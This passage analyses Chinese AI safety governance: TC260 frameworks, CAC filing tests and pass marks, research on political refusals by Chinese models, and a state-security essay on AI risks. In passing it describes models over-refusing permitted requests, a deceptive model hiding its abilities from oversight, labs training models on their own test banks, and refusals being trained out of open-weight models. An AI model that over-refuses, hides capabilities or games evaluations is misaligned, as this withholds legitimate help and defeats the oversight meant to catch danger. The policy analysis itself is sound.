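Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control" (失控). The term can mean that a machine stops following its rules, or that people lose the ability to manage it. If a lab's model breaks its rules but its engineers can still switch it off, whether this counts as loss of control depends on which meaning an official has in mind.

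The countermeasures in version 1.0 are thin. It classes AI's escape from human control as an ethical risk, and TC260 lists only two measures against ethical risks. One is to filter data and check outputs for discrimination, and the other is to have emergency controls for AI in sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Neither has much to do with a deceptive model in a laboratory. Version 2.0 is better because it includes human control at critical stages and a circuit breaker, which would at least let the lab stop the model. But a circuit breaker helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, which is less likely if the model hides its abilities.

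The frameworks leave most of the work to companies. In version 1.0, developers are supposed to test their models regularly, but they set the objectives and scope of the tests and write their own reports. The guidelines for companies that provide AI services require them to report safety incidents to the authorities, but the guidelines for developers do not. TC260 proposed a separate system for sharing information about threats with both groups but gave no details. A lab that had not yet released its deceptive model could therefore follow the developer guidelines without ever telling the government about the model.

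Officials described a more layered system for version 3.0. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, said that it combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the academy among the bodies that took part in the drafting. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies have the main responsibility and should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. The government is to concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation.

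This division of labour is plausible, but it would not yet lead to an inspector examining the lab's model. Li did not say which regulator would do the spot checks or what would trigger them. The Straits Times says that China's standards allow developers to commission third-party assessments, not that they require them to. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American developer Anthropic has advocated.

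Even willing inspectors would need good tests, and Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre told Chinese state media that some are missing. He said routine professional testing is still lacking for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, and that the gap needed urgent attention.

One state-linked testing programme became narrower. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" in its AI safety benchmark of April 2024. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out that the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Hallucination is easier to measure and affects far more users,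 which may be why CAICT kept it. In a report of January 2026, CAICT acknowledged that safety evaluation was becoming more difficult and that traditional management methods were poorly suited to AI.

The lab would also need to know how much deception is unacceptable. Version 1.0 proposes registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes "a certain threshold", but gives no figure. The five grades in version 2.0 are closer to a usable scale, although Sheehan and Singer find them "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt them. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, proposes safety thresholds and worst-case planning to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". This is an academic proposal, but the school trains senior Party officials.

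If the lab released the model anyway, the framework would provide no penalty. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow. Officials could punish the lab under another rule, for example if the model produced banned content, but the deception might never come up.

### How a framework becomes binding

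TC260's frameworks can gain legal force through standards. Chinese national standards can be mandatory standards, recommended standards or guidance documents. A recommended standard can become nearly compulsory if a regulator uses it to decide whether a service may launch. TC260's standard for testing generative AI services, in force since November 2025, works roughly this way and deals mostly with content.

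TC260 has moved quickly from framework to standards on some subjects. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. By October of that year, some standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for classifying and grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary one from NIST, America's standards institute, and expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster.

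Labelling was an easy place to start, though, because companies can add a label without changing how they train a model, and an inspector can see whether the label is there. A standard for deceptive models would need agreement on a test that the models could not cheat. In its translation of SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET doubts that companies will follow even the stricter parts of the existing generative AI standard, because competition is fierce and labs release new models quickly.

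Work on loss of control has gone furthest on AI agents. In guidelines issued jointly in May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry asked developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Under the guidelines, users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say. The listed risks include "operational loss of control", poisoned data and manipulated algorithms.

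The word "operational" narrows the idea considerably. An agent that deletes a company's files because it misunderstood an instruction is out of control in this sense, even though it isn't seeking power. Regulators will encounter such accidents far more often than attempts to escape. But the abilities the guidelines call for would also be useful against escape attempts, since a company that can't interrupt an agent acting on a misunderstanding certainly can't interrupt one that is trying to escape.

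China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could provide the penalty that the frameworks lack, because Chinese law bars companies from selling products or providing services that fail a mandatory standard.

The drafters already have some material to use. An appendix to version 3.0 contains a risk-management framework for agents. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, likens the framework to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and the operator cancels the agent's credentials when retiring it. China has also published a guidance document on agent identity.

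The agent standard will probably apply to products that companies offer to others. If so, it would leave the same gap as the filing process, and the lab could keep using its deceptive model internally to write code or train a successor. TC260's concern about self-improving AI is mostly about such internal use. No binding Chinese standard so far appears to require a lab to test an unreleased model for weapons knowledge or resistance to shutdown.

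### The experts behind the agenda

Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more than most Chinese institutions to define what such tests should look for. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers should never allow and "yellow lines" as early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. These lines are meant to set the thresholds that TC260 left open, but like TC260's frameworks, they are voluntary.

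Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, criticized AI companies in the CAC's official magazine in June 2026. He argued that they build their models first and add safety guardrails later, and that China must stop treating safety as an afterthought. Zhou is an adviser who clearly has access to the regulator, since its own magazine published his criticism. His complaint suggests that nearly two years of voluntary frameworks had not changed how the labs work.

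Other experts on frontier risk also have public platforms, but they don't control what their audience takes from an event. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, spoke at a Beijing symposium on frontier AI risks two days before Xi's speech in July. *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global*, a report in the Party-run Global Times, gave much of its space to a hidden tracking code in an Anthropic product and to Western "double standards".

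In September, Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, called OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shocking and said that nobody could rely on countries or companies to restrain themselves, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作*. He wants countries to coordinate and put safety ahead of competition. He also admitted that experts were still working out the threshold at which an accident is serious enough for one government to tell another.

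### How much influence the experts have

Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as a sign of real and growing concern. They acknowledge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, but think that detailed work on countermeasures may be giving substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk. They also argue that the framework is mainly for use within China. Officials released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and TC260 soon began writing Chinese standards based on it.

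Channing Lee is more sceptical. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), an article for the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, Lee argues that the people in China who worry about frontier risk have little institutional power.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter commentary on version 2.0, gives some support to Lee's view. It reports that academic debate is lively but has limited influence on policy, and that the CAC is in no hurry to write new binding laws. The CAC keeps its influence partly through the annual frameworks, so it has a bureaucratic reason to publish a new one every September even if nobody there fears catastrophe. The commentary also predicted that a new World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety association, as the country's main vehicle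 for AI safety abroad.

That prediction has held up fairly well. Xi presented the new organisation in Shanghai in July 2026 as a response to the needs of developing countries, and TC260 names it in version 3.0 as a platform for international cooperation. If the diplomats' organisation takes over CnAISDA's role abroad, scientists who worry about extreme risks will probably lose some influence there.

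China has also made more diplomatic use of the framework since Sheehan and Singer wrote. On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 came out, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it when journalists asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Xi was about to visit Washington. Some of the stronger language may therefore be for foreign readers, but this diplomatic use doesn't make the text insincere, since TC260 again launched it at Cybersecurity Week and officials discussed its gaps on Chinese state media.

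The two readings disagree less than they seem to, because Sheehan and Singer assess what officials believe, while Lee assesses who can make a lab do something. The experts have had considerable success with the frameworks' wording. In two years, the frameworks went from listing loss of control last among ethical problems to describing it as a documented fault in current models. The experts have had much less success with enforcement. Changing that would depend on the CAC, which decides what the filing process tests for, and on the agencies behind the agent standard, which will decide how strict that standard is.

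Giving these experts more influence would not necessarily lead to centralisation either. Zhou wants labs to consider safety earlier, Weng wants thresholds, and Zhang wants governments to coordinate. A lab could meet all of these demands and remain private, although the state would need far more access to its unreleased models than it has now.

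## Content rules as a working system of control over models

China's 2023 rule on generative AI, with its safety assessment before public launch, now governs a large market. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the CAC, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The total at the end of 2025 was 748, as MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports, so it grew by about two-thirds in ten months. (This is not a count of models or of companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.)

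The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. A hypothetical example illustrates how much control they give the state. Suppose a private Chinese lab is training a new language model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot.

### Which services have to file

The Interim Measures require labs to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of ideals that includes patriotism and harmony. In practice, this is mainly a ban on content such as calls to overthrow the political system, support for separatism, and anything that undermines "social stability".

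The lab also has to find out whether its chatbot needs a security assessment. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures required one from every provider. The final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). It doesn't define the phrase, but a chatbot that answers questions from millions of people clearly qualifies.

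Regulators used the phrase "social mobilization capabilities" before they applied it to AI models. It appeared in rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 and in rules on synthetic media from January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). The test made good sense for news feeds and short videos. For AI models, it means that a service needs an assessment if it could sway opinion or bring people together, regardless of how powerful the model is. A model that designs proteins for a few specialists might be far more dangerous than a chatbot and still have no social mobilization capabilities.

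A company skips the full process if it only connects its app to a model that another company has already filed. It registers the app with the local cyberspace office instead, and companies had registered 955 apps and functions this way by the end of October. A company that trains its own model normally has to file. So does one that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers for the public, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026). Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, is a grey area because no published rule specifies how much of it turns a filed model into a new one.

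The lab in this example has trained its own model, so it needs to file.

### Sampling the training data

Two documents explain how to test a model for filing. The original guidance was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The 2025 national standard from SAMR and SAC, China's market regulator and standards administration, kept nearly all of the guidance's numbers. It moved many of them into an appendix "for reference" but left the limit on bad data sources and the pass mark for the model's answers in the main text.

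The labs helped write the national standard that their own models are tested against. Its listed drafters include DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Before collecting data, a lab takes a random sample from each source, such as a website or an open dataset, and checks it for "illegal and unhealthy information". If more than 5% of the data contains such information, the lab must not collect from that source. The lab checks again after collection, with the same limit.

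The lab then filters all the data and tests the result. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. Under the national standard, the lab runs these tests separately on text, images, audio and video.

A sample of 4,000 is enough to estimate the percentage of clean data in a dataset of any size, even one drawn from a large part of the internet. If 96% of the data is clean, the sample result will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of that figure. The pass mark is a bigger weakness than the sample size because it lets some bad data through. If 2% of a billion documents are bad, the model still has 20 million bad documents to learn from. The lab therefore can't rely on filtering alone and has to train the model not to repeat what it has learned from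 them.

### Keyword lists, question banks and pass marks

Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others are commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to individuals (such as defamation), and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

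The lab must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks to core socialist values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the lab chooses most of the library itself.

The lab also writes three banks of test questions and updates them every month. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so that a model can't pass by refusing every question about China.

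The national standard's tests are as follows.

| What the lab tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
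| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

In the 2024 version, keyword and classification model checks were separate tests (a classification model is a program that sorts text into categories), so the lab had to reach 90% three times instead of twice.

The tests of answers apply to the model's original output, before the lab processes it. A filter that deletes bad answers therefore wouldn't help the lab pass, even though it is the easiest way to censor a chatbot. The model itself has to produce acceptable answers, which usually means building the restrictions into its weights.

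### What a pass proves

Suppose people check 1,000 answers and the model passes if at least 900 are acceptable. If the model gives acceptable answers 92% of the time, the expected number of acceptable answers is 920. The standard deviation, which measures how much the result varies by chance, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 8.6. The pass mark is more than two standard deviations below the expected result, so the model passes about 99 times in 100.

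A model that complies 88% of the time gives 880 acceptable answers out of 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10.3. It needs 900 to pass, which it reaches about 3 times in 100. A model that complies exactly 90% of the time passes slightly more often than it fails.

The lab must reach 90% in both the manual and software checks. If the two samples were independent and both checks equally strict, the 92% model would pass both about 98 times in 100, and the 88% model less than once in 1,000. The refusal test is less precise because it uses only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse still reaches 95% about one time in ten.

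The main test measures a model's average performance on a given bank of questions quite well, but the lab writes the bank. The lab can choose easy questions and train the model on the questions it will later be tested on. The national standard even suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a reasonable way to fix known problems, but a high score may then show only that the model has learned the bank.

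The average also doesn't show which topics a model fails on. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the lab needs only 50 (2.5%) on subversion. A model could fail all 50 and still pass easily if it did well on the rest. The mark also counts an insult about someone's age the same as instructions for a terrorist attack.

Finally, real requests for forbidden content are rarely as direct as test questions. Users may invent a story around the request or spread it over several messages. Under the national standard, labs should monitor for malicious inputs once the service is running, but meeting the 90% pass mark is weak evidence of how well a model handles users who keep trying.

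### From the assessment to the launch

The lab can carry out the assessment itself or pay a third party to do it. If the lab does it, the 2024 rules require the report to be signed by the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the whole safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. One person can fill two of these roles. The signatures make particular managers answerable for the results.

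A failed test does not automatically end the application. A lab that misses a requirement can show that another measure has the same effect or submit a plan for meeting the requirement later. The report then concludes that the lab has "partially" met the requirements. TC260 did not specify whether regulators should accept such a report, so officials have some discretion despite the exact pass marks. They can also try the model themselves, since the lab must give them access.

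Filing has become faster, at least in Beijing. City officials said in February 2026 that the average time had fallen to two months and that companies there had filed 216 large models, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city also offers companies one-to-one guidance, and a local government that competes for AI companies has good reason to help them file.

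When the chatbot launches, the lab has to label the chatbot's output. Rules in force since 1 September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry a visible notice and a hidden label in the file's metadata, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The hidden label lets a platform recognise synthetic content that someone has copied from the chatbot and posted elsewhere. In Shanghai, more than 30 companies have agreed to recognise one another's hidden labels. These rules help against rumours and fraud, but they do not limit what a model can do.

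The lab also has to monitor its users. In 2024, TC260 wanted companies to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The national standard lets each company set its own limit, as long as it tells users what the limit is.

A TC260 guide from September 2025 sets out when companies should report serious incidents. It sorts incidents into four grades, with serious violations of core socialist values in the upper grades alongside large data leaks. A company should report such an incident immediately if it happens five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could have a bad influence on society. Few companies would want to argue that a serious political error by their chatbot doesn't meet the last condition.

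### Penalties and campaigns

The Interim Measures leave most penalties to older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws provide none, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they can make it suspend the service. Suspension would be a harsh punishment for a lab that earns money from Chinese users.

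Much of the enforcement comes in campaigns. In April 2026 the CAC's Party office began a nationwide campaign against misuse of AI applications, with failure to file or register as one of its main targets. In the first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to *企业AI备案了吗？*. The number of products was more than six times the total number of services and apps that companies had filed or registered by October. The two figures count different things, and many of the 14,000 products were probably small, but the comparison suggests that a large part of the market never filed or registered.

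Well-known labs find evasion much harder. A company whose chatbot has tens of millions of users can't hide it from the CAC, and it needs good relations with regulators for the rest of its business. The system therefore probably works best on the labs that matter most to centralisation.

### What experiments find in Chinese models

If the system works, Chinese models should avoid political topics that other models discuss. Pan and Xu tested this in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports on China, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

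They put the questions to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, Baidu's Ernie Bot, DeepSeek and ChatGLM, an earlier model from the company now called Z.ai) and, for comparison, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the others 0% to 3%, according to the summary in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and were more often inaccurate.

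A general lack of ability can't easily explain this, because the gap narrowed when Pan and Xu asked less sensitive questions. But the models they compared differ in much more than the law they are under, including their training data and intended customers. The models are also old by 2026 standards, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They tested ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community. One experiment changed only the setting of a political request, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Another varied whether the request was for or against the government and whether it would help people act together.

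The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse requests about China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests involving opinion, even if the event was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a very similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together. The pattern also fits the old legal phrase about "social mobilization capabilities".

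The models were cruder than the human censors, though. They refused some criticism that had nothing to do with organising, although they could distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A state may want to hear some complaints because they help it find bad officials, but a company gains nothing from allowing them and may get into trouble, so it is safer for the company to refuse too much.

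The pass marks for refusals do little to prevent this. The lab writes the bank of questions that the model should answer, so it can fill the bank with safe questions about Chinese history. The model could stay below the 5% limit and still refuse half of Pan and Xu's questions. The limit also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so a reply that repeats the official line does not count as a refusal.

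### How much of this comes from regulation

None of these experiments can isolate the effect of the Interim Measures. Liu and colleagues say that comparing models from different countries cannot identify a causal effect of regulation, and their own method shows which requests a model refuses but not why its developer built it to refuse them. A better test would compare a lab's models from before and after August 2023, but few Chinese chatbots were available to the public before then. Even with that test, it would be hard to separate the effect of the Measures from that of the internet censorship Chinese companies had been subject to for years.

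Other causes play some part. Slanted answers can come from the training data, because the Chinese-language internet contains a lot of state media and little criticism of the Party. Refusals can also have causes other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refuse more questions about Chinese political figures than about those from other regions. But some of the refusals it counted occurred because the model lacked information about the person, and Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, which Chinese censorship doesn't explain well.

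Models from outside China sometimes behave in a similar way. In tests run from Australia, the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its content decisions, gave ten commercial models, most of them American, identical political requests about ten countries. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes acted as if the speech laws of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere. If American models can behave this way without a Chinese regulator, some of the refusals in Chinese models may also have arisen without one.

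Regulation is still the best explanation for a large part of the gap. Chinese labs have to show that their models refuse certain political questions, they know the pass mark, and their models refuse those questions far more often than other models do. The requirement very likely has some effect, but the size of that effect is unknown.

Liu and colleagues also found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick. Frequent refusal may still be enough for censorship, since a small obstacle deters most people and the authorities can tolerate a few determined users getting past it.

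### Models that the public never uses

The Interim Measures do not apply to the research, development or use of generative AI that is not offered to the public in China. *企业AI备案了吗？* explains that tools a company provides only to its own staff are also generally outside the rules.

The system applies to the lab in the example only because the lab wants to launch a chatbot. It could use a much more powerful model internally, or serve only foreign customers, without filing anything. Open-weight release is less clear, but the filing duty seems to fall mainly on whoever offers the model to the Chinese public as a service, which may not be the company that trained it.

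The rules on data already affect labs during training. A lab that hopes to file next year needs records of its data sources now, and it will probably filter the data for all its models instead of keeping a separate, unfiltered set. But these rules concern only what the data contains. The lab doesn't have to tell anyone how much computing power it is using, what the unfinished model can do, or which employees have access to it.

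The exemption is a serious gap for a regulator worried about loss of control over AI, but it makes sense for one concerned with content. The public cannot use a company's internal model to spread rumours or organise a protest, and requiring every university and start-up to file its experiments would slow research for very little benefit.

### Filing as a base for catastrophic-risk control

Filing would be a useful base for controlling the misuse of public chatbots. Ng suggested that officials could test whether chatbots help users with biological weapons. Officials would only have to add the subject to the list of 31 risks, and the leading labs already employ people who write test questions and sign reports.

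In its 2024 filing guidance, TC260 told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and biological and chemical weapons. But that sentence is in chapter 4, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so labs didn't have to test for any of these dangers or mention them in their reports. The main text of the 2025 national standard has no such sentence.

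The omission is evidence of TC260's priorities. The committee was writing about loss of control in its voluntary frameworks at the time, so it knew the subject. But when it prepared a standard that companies would have to meet, it specified a minimum number of questions on age discrimination and none on weapons. Perhaps it thought that nobody had good enough tests yet, or it may have wanted to keep the more speculative risks in a separate document. Either way, companies already had to test for political content but not for catastrophic risk.

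The testing method would also need to change. A 90% pass mark is tolerable when a failure means an offensive answer, but it would be far too low for a model that can help to make a pathogen. Even if a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 questions, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean many dangerous answers across millions of users.

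Tests for dangerous capabilities also need different skills. An official can see at once that an answer insults a national hero, but the CAC would need biologists to judge whether laboratory instructions would work, and engineers who know how to bring out a model's full capabilities. Companies filed 133 services in September and October, more than two a day. The CAC couldn't test them all this thoroughly, so it would have to select the few most capable models, perhaps by the computing power used to train them. The present trigger is based on public opinion and gives the CAC no way to identify those models.

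### Does filing make centralisation unnecessary?

Fear of uncontrolled information gives Beijing little reason to take decisions away from the labs, because private companies already censor their models at their own expense. They tend to refuse more requests than they need to, and the state can suspend their services if they refuse too few. Taking over DeepSeek would not make its chatbot easier to censor, because engineers at a state-owned lab would face the same technical problems and have much the same tools.

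The main weak point in the content rules is that users can train the political restrictions out of a model with open weights. This is a limited concern for censors, because a company that offers such a model to the Chinese public has to file it with regulators, and models modified for private use reach few people.

The argument is much weaker for the other motives, because filing would not reassure officials who feared what the labs were building. Those officials could add regulation, for example by requiring labs to report large training runs and admit inspectors, or they could start deciding for themselves which labs may build the most powerful models. The content rules make more regulation easier, since Chinese labs and regulators have years of practice with tests and reports, but they don't rule out officials choosing the labs.

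Filing could become a tool of centralisation. The requirements leave officials enough discretion to delay a lab they dislike or favour one they trust, and a lab that can't file can't sell its chatbot in China. If the CAC began to approve only a handful of large models, it would be deciding which labs succeed without owning any of them. The figures for 2026 suggest the opposite trend, with nearly 500 new filings in ten months.

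## Regime security and social unrest as reasons for control

The content rules cover what AI services tell the Chinese public. They do little about foreign intelligence services, which have no reason to file their models with the CAC, or about people who forge videos with downloaded software. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, devoted much of an essay on AI, published on 13 September 2026, to dangers like these. The New York Times, in a report Infobae carried in Spanish, called the essay the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks.

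Chen published the essay in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen opens with eight points from Xi Jinping's statements on AI, starting with its importance as a strategic industry. Innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Even the minister responsible for protecting the regime presents security as a condition for developing AI, and nothing in this opening suggests that he wants less development.

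### Six risks, in Chen's order

Chen lists six risks: threats to political security, more powerful cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign monopoly over technology, strain on the governance of society, and a new form of warfare. The finance portal JRJ reprinted this passage in Chinese.

Chen introduces the political risk with figures on the spread of AI. By June 2026 Chinese AI products had more than 500 million users and processed over 140 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a day. He says that "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives use deepfakes, AI-written text and "smart water armies" (automated accounts that pose as ordinary users), which let them produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk and stir up antagonism. He calls this public-opinion warfare and "cognitive warfare" (attempts to change what a population believes and how it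 reacts), and says it directly threatens China's political system and ideology.

The figures don't support the argument very well. Chinese chatbots have to pass the CAC's content tests, so half a billion people using them doesn't obviously help a foreign propagandist. The scale of use does explain why the ministry is paying attention, since a technology that so many people use every day is a matter of public order whatever its particular dangers.

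The fourth risk is about the United States, though Chen doesn't name it. He accuses "certain countries" of using national security as a pretext for blacklists, technology controls, monopolies over industry standards and closed-source ecosystems. The fifth is closest to what a Western reader would call AI ethics. Chen warns that opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify social bias, that companies may misuse personal information, and that nobody may be clearly responsible for a machine's decision. He adds that laws and ethical principles keep falling behind the technology. On warfare, he cites the American and Israeli conflict with Iran, in which AI helped combine intelligence and identify targets.

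Most of these dangers come from abroad, and Chen doesn't name a Chinese lab as the source of any of them. The list also omits loss of control, which Xi had raised in Shanghai two months earlier, and unemployment.

### From a forged video to unrest

Chen doesn't explain how a deepfake would threaten the regime, but Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, described one way in the New York Times report. A forged video could show a Chinese official, perhaps Xi himself, making an announcement he never made. If it spread quickly and people believed it, it would cause chaos.

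To do political damage, a forged clip must reach many people before the censors remove it. Automated accounts help by posting it in thousands of places and making it look as if others already believe it. Some viewers must then act on it, for example by withdrawing their savings or gathering outside a government office. The official denial may come too late, or people may not trust it. Chen's text covers cheap production, mass distribution and incitement, but not the last steps, which depend on how much people already trust the government.

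Fear of deepfakes is a good reason for Beijing to tighten rules on platforms and accounts but a poor reason to take over a lab such as DeepSeek, because controlling the frontier labs would solve only part of the problem. A forger doesn't need China's best model and can use open-weight software that adds no label to the video. Censors have a better chance of stopping a fake video on the platforms where it spreads, which Beijing already controls closely.

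Text is different because the quality of the model matters. Cowhig's introduction to the translation points to networks that could produce persuasive and varied writing on an industrial scale. Older bot networks were easy to find because they often repeated the same message, but a good language model can give each account its own voice and let it argue with real users. Chinese open-weight models would be suitable once someone had trained out their refusals. An official who took cognitive warfare very seriously could argue for restricting open release, although Chen's complaint about closed-source ecosystems is a reason not to.

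### Cyberattacks, leaks and foreign models

Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking has changed. He says some countries and organisations can now find software flaws quickly and in bulk, link them into a path of attack and carry out complex operations automatically. This makes attacks cheaper and lowers the skill they require, which puts China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China.

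Western governments have said similar things. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but Martin found no matching rise in attacks. An Anthropic report published in the days before Chen's essay gives some support to his point about skill. It describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for vulnerabilities and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

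That case also fits poorly with Chen's account, which presents the danger as mainly foreign and doesn't discuss China's own offensive operations. If students in Hunan can do this with an American model, others could do it against Chinese targets with a Chinese open-weight model once one is good enough. Chen's second risk therefore applies to Chinese labs too, even though his examples are American.

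On espionage, he says foreign agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. But he also blames people in China who, he says, send sensitive material abroad by processing it with foreign AI products. He criticises open-source AI agents such as OpenClaw, nicknamed the "lobster", which became hugely popular in the first half of 2026. Outsiders could take over the permissions that users had given it on their devices, and it could leak their information.

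A leading Chinese lab may have caused a leak of this kind. In the week before the essay appeared, Anthropic said that Moonshot had redirected its users' queries to Claude. According to the New York Times report, the queries included video surveillance linked to the Chinese military and confidential information from well-known Chinese technology companies. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot's customers were unknowingly sending secrets to an American company, and warnings about foreign chatbots would not have helped.

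This gives the Ministry of State Security a stronger reason to look inside a lab than anything in the passage on deepfakes. An inspector could check where a company sends its users' data. But the reason is counter-intelligence, and inspection would deal with it. The state wouldn't need to decide what Moonshot trains. (Chen's list doesn't mention the accusation, and he may well have written it before Anthropic made it.)

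### What changed between April and September

Chen had written about AI five months earlier in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. Party members generally treat articles there as political guidance, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). Chen's article surveyed threats to China around the world. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) highlighted its warning that military AI was becoming an important part of great-power rivalry.

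In September, Chen put political security first and warfare last. The new order may reflect the two articles' different subjects and readers rather than a change of mind. In April he was writing about every kind of national security, so it made sense to discuss AI alongside armies and foreign rivals. In September he was writing about AI alone, in the internet regulator's magazine, where rumours and online opinion were bound to feature.

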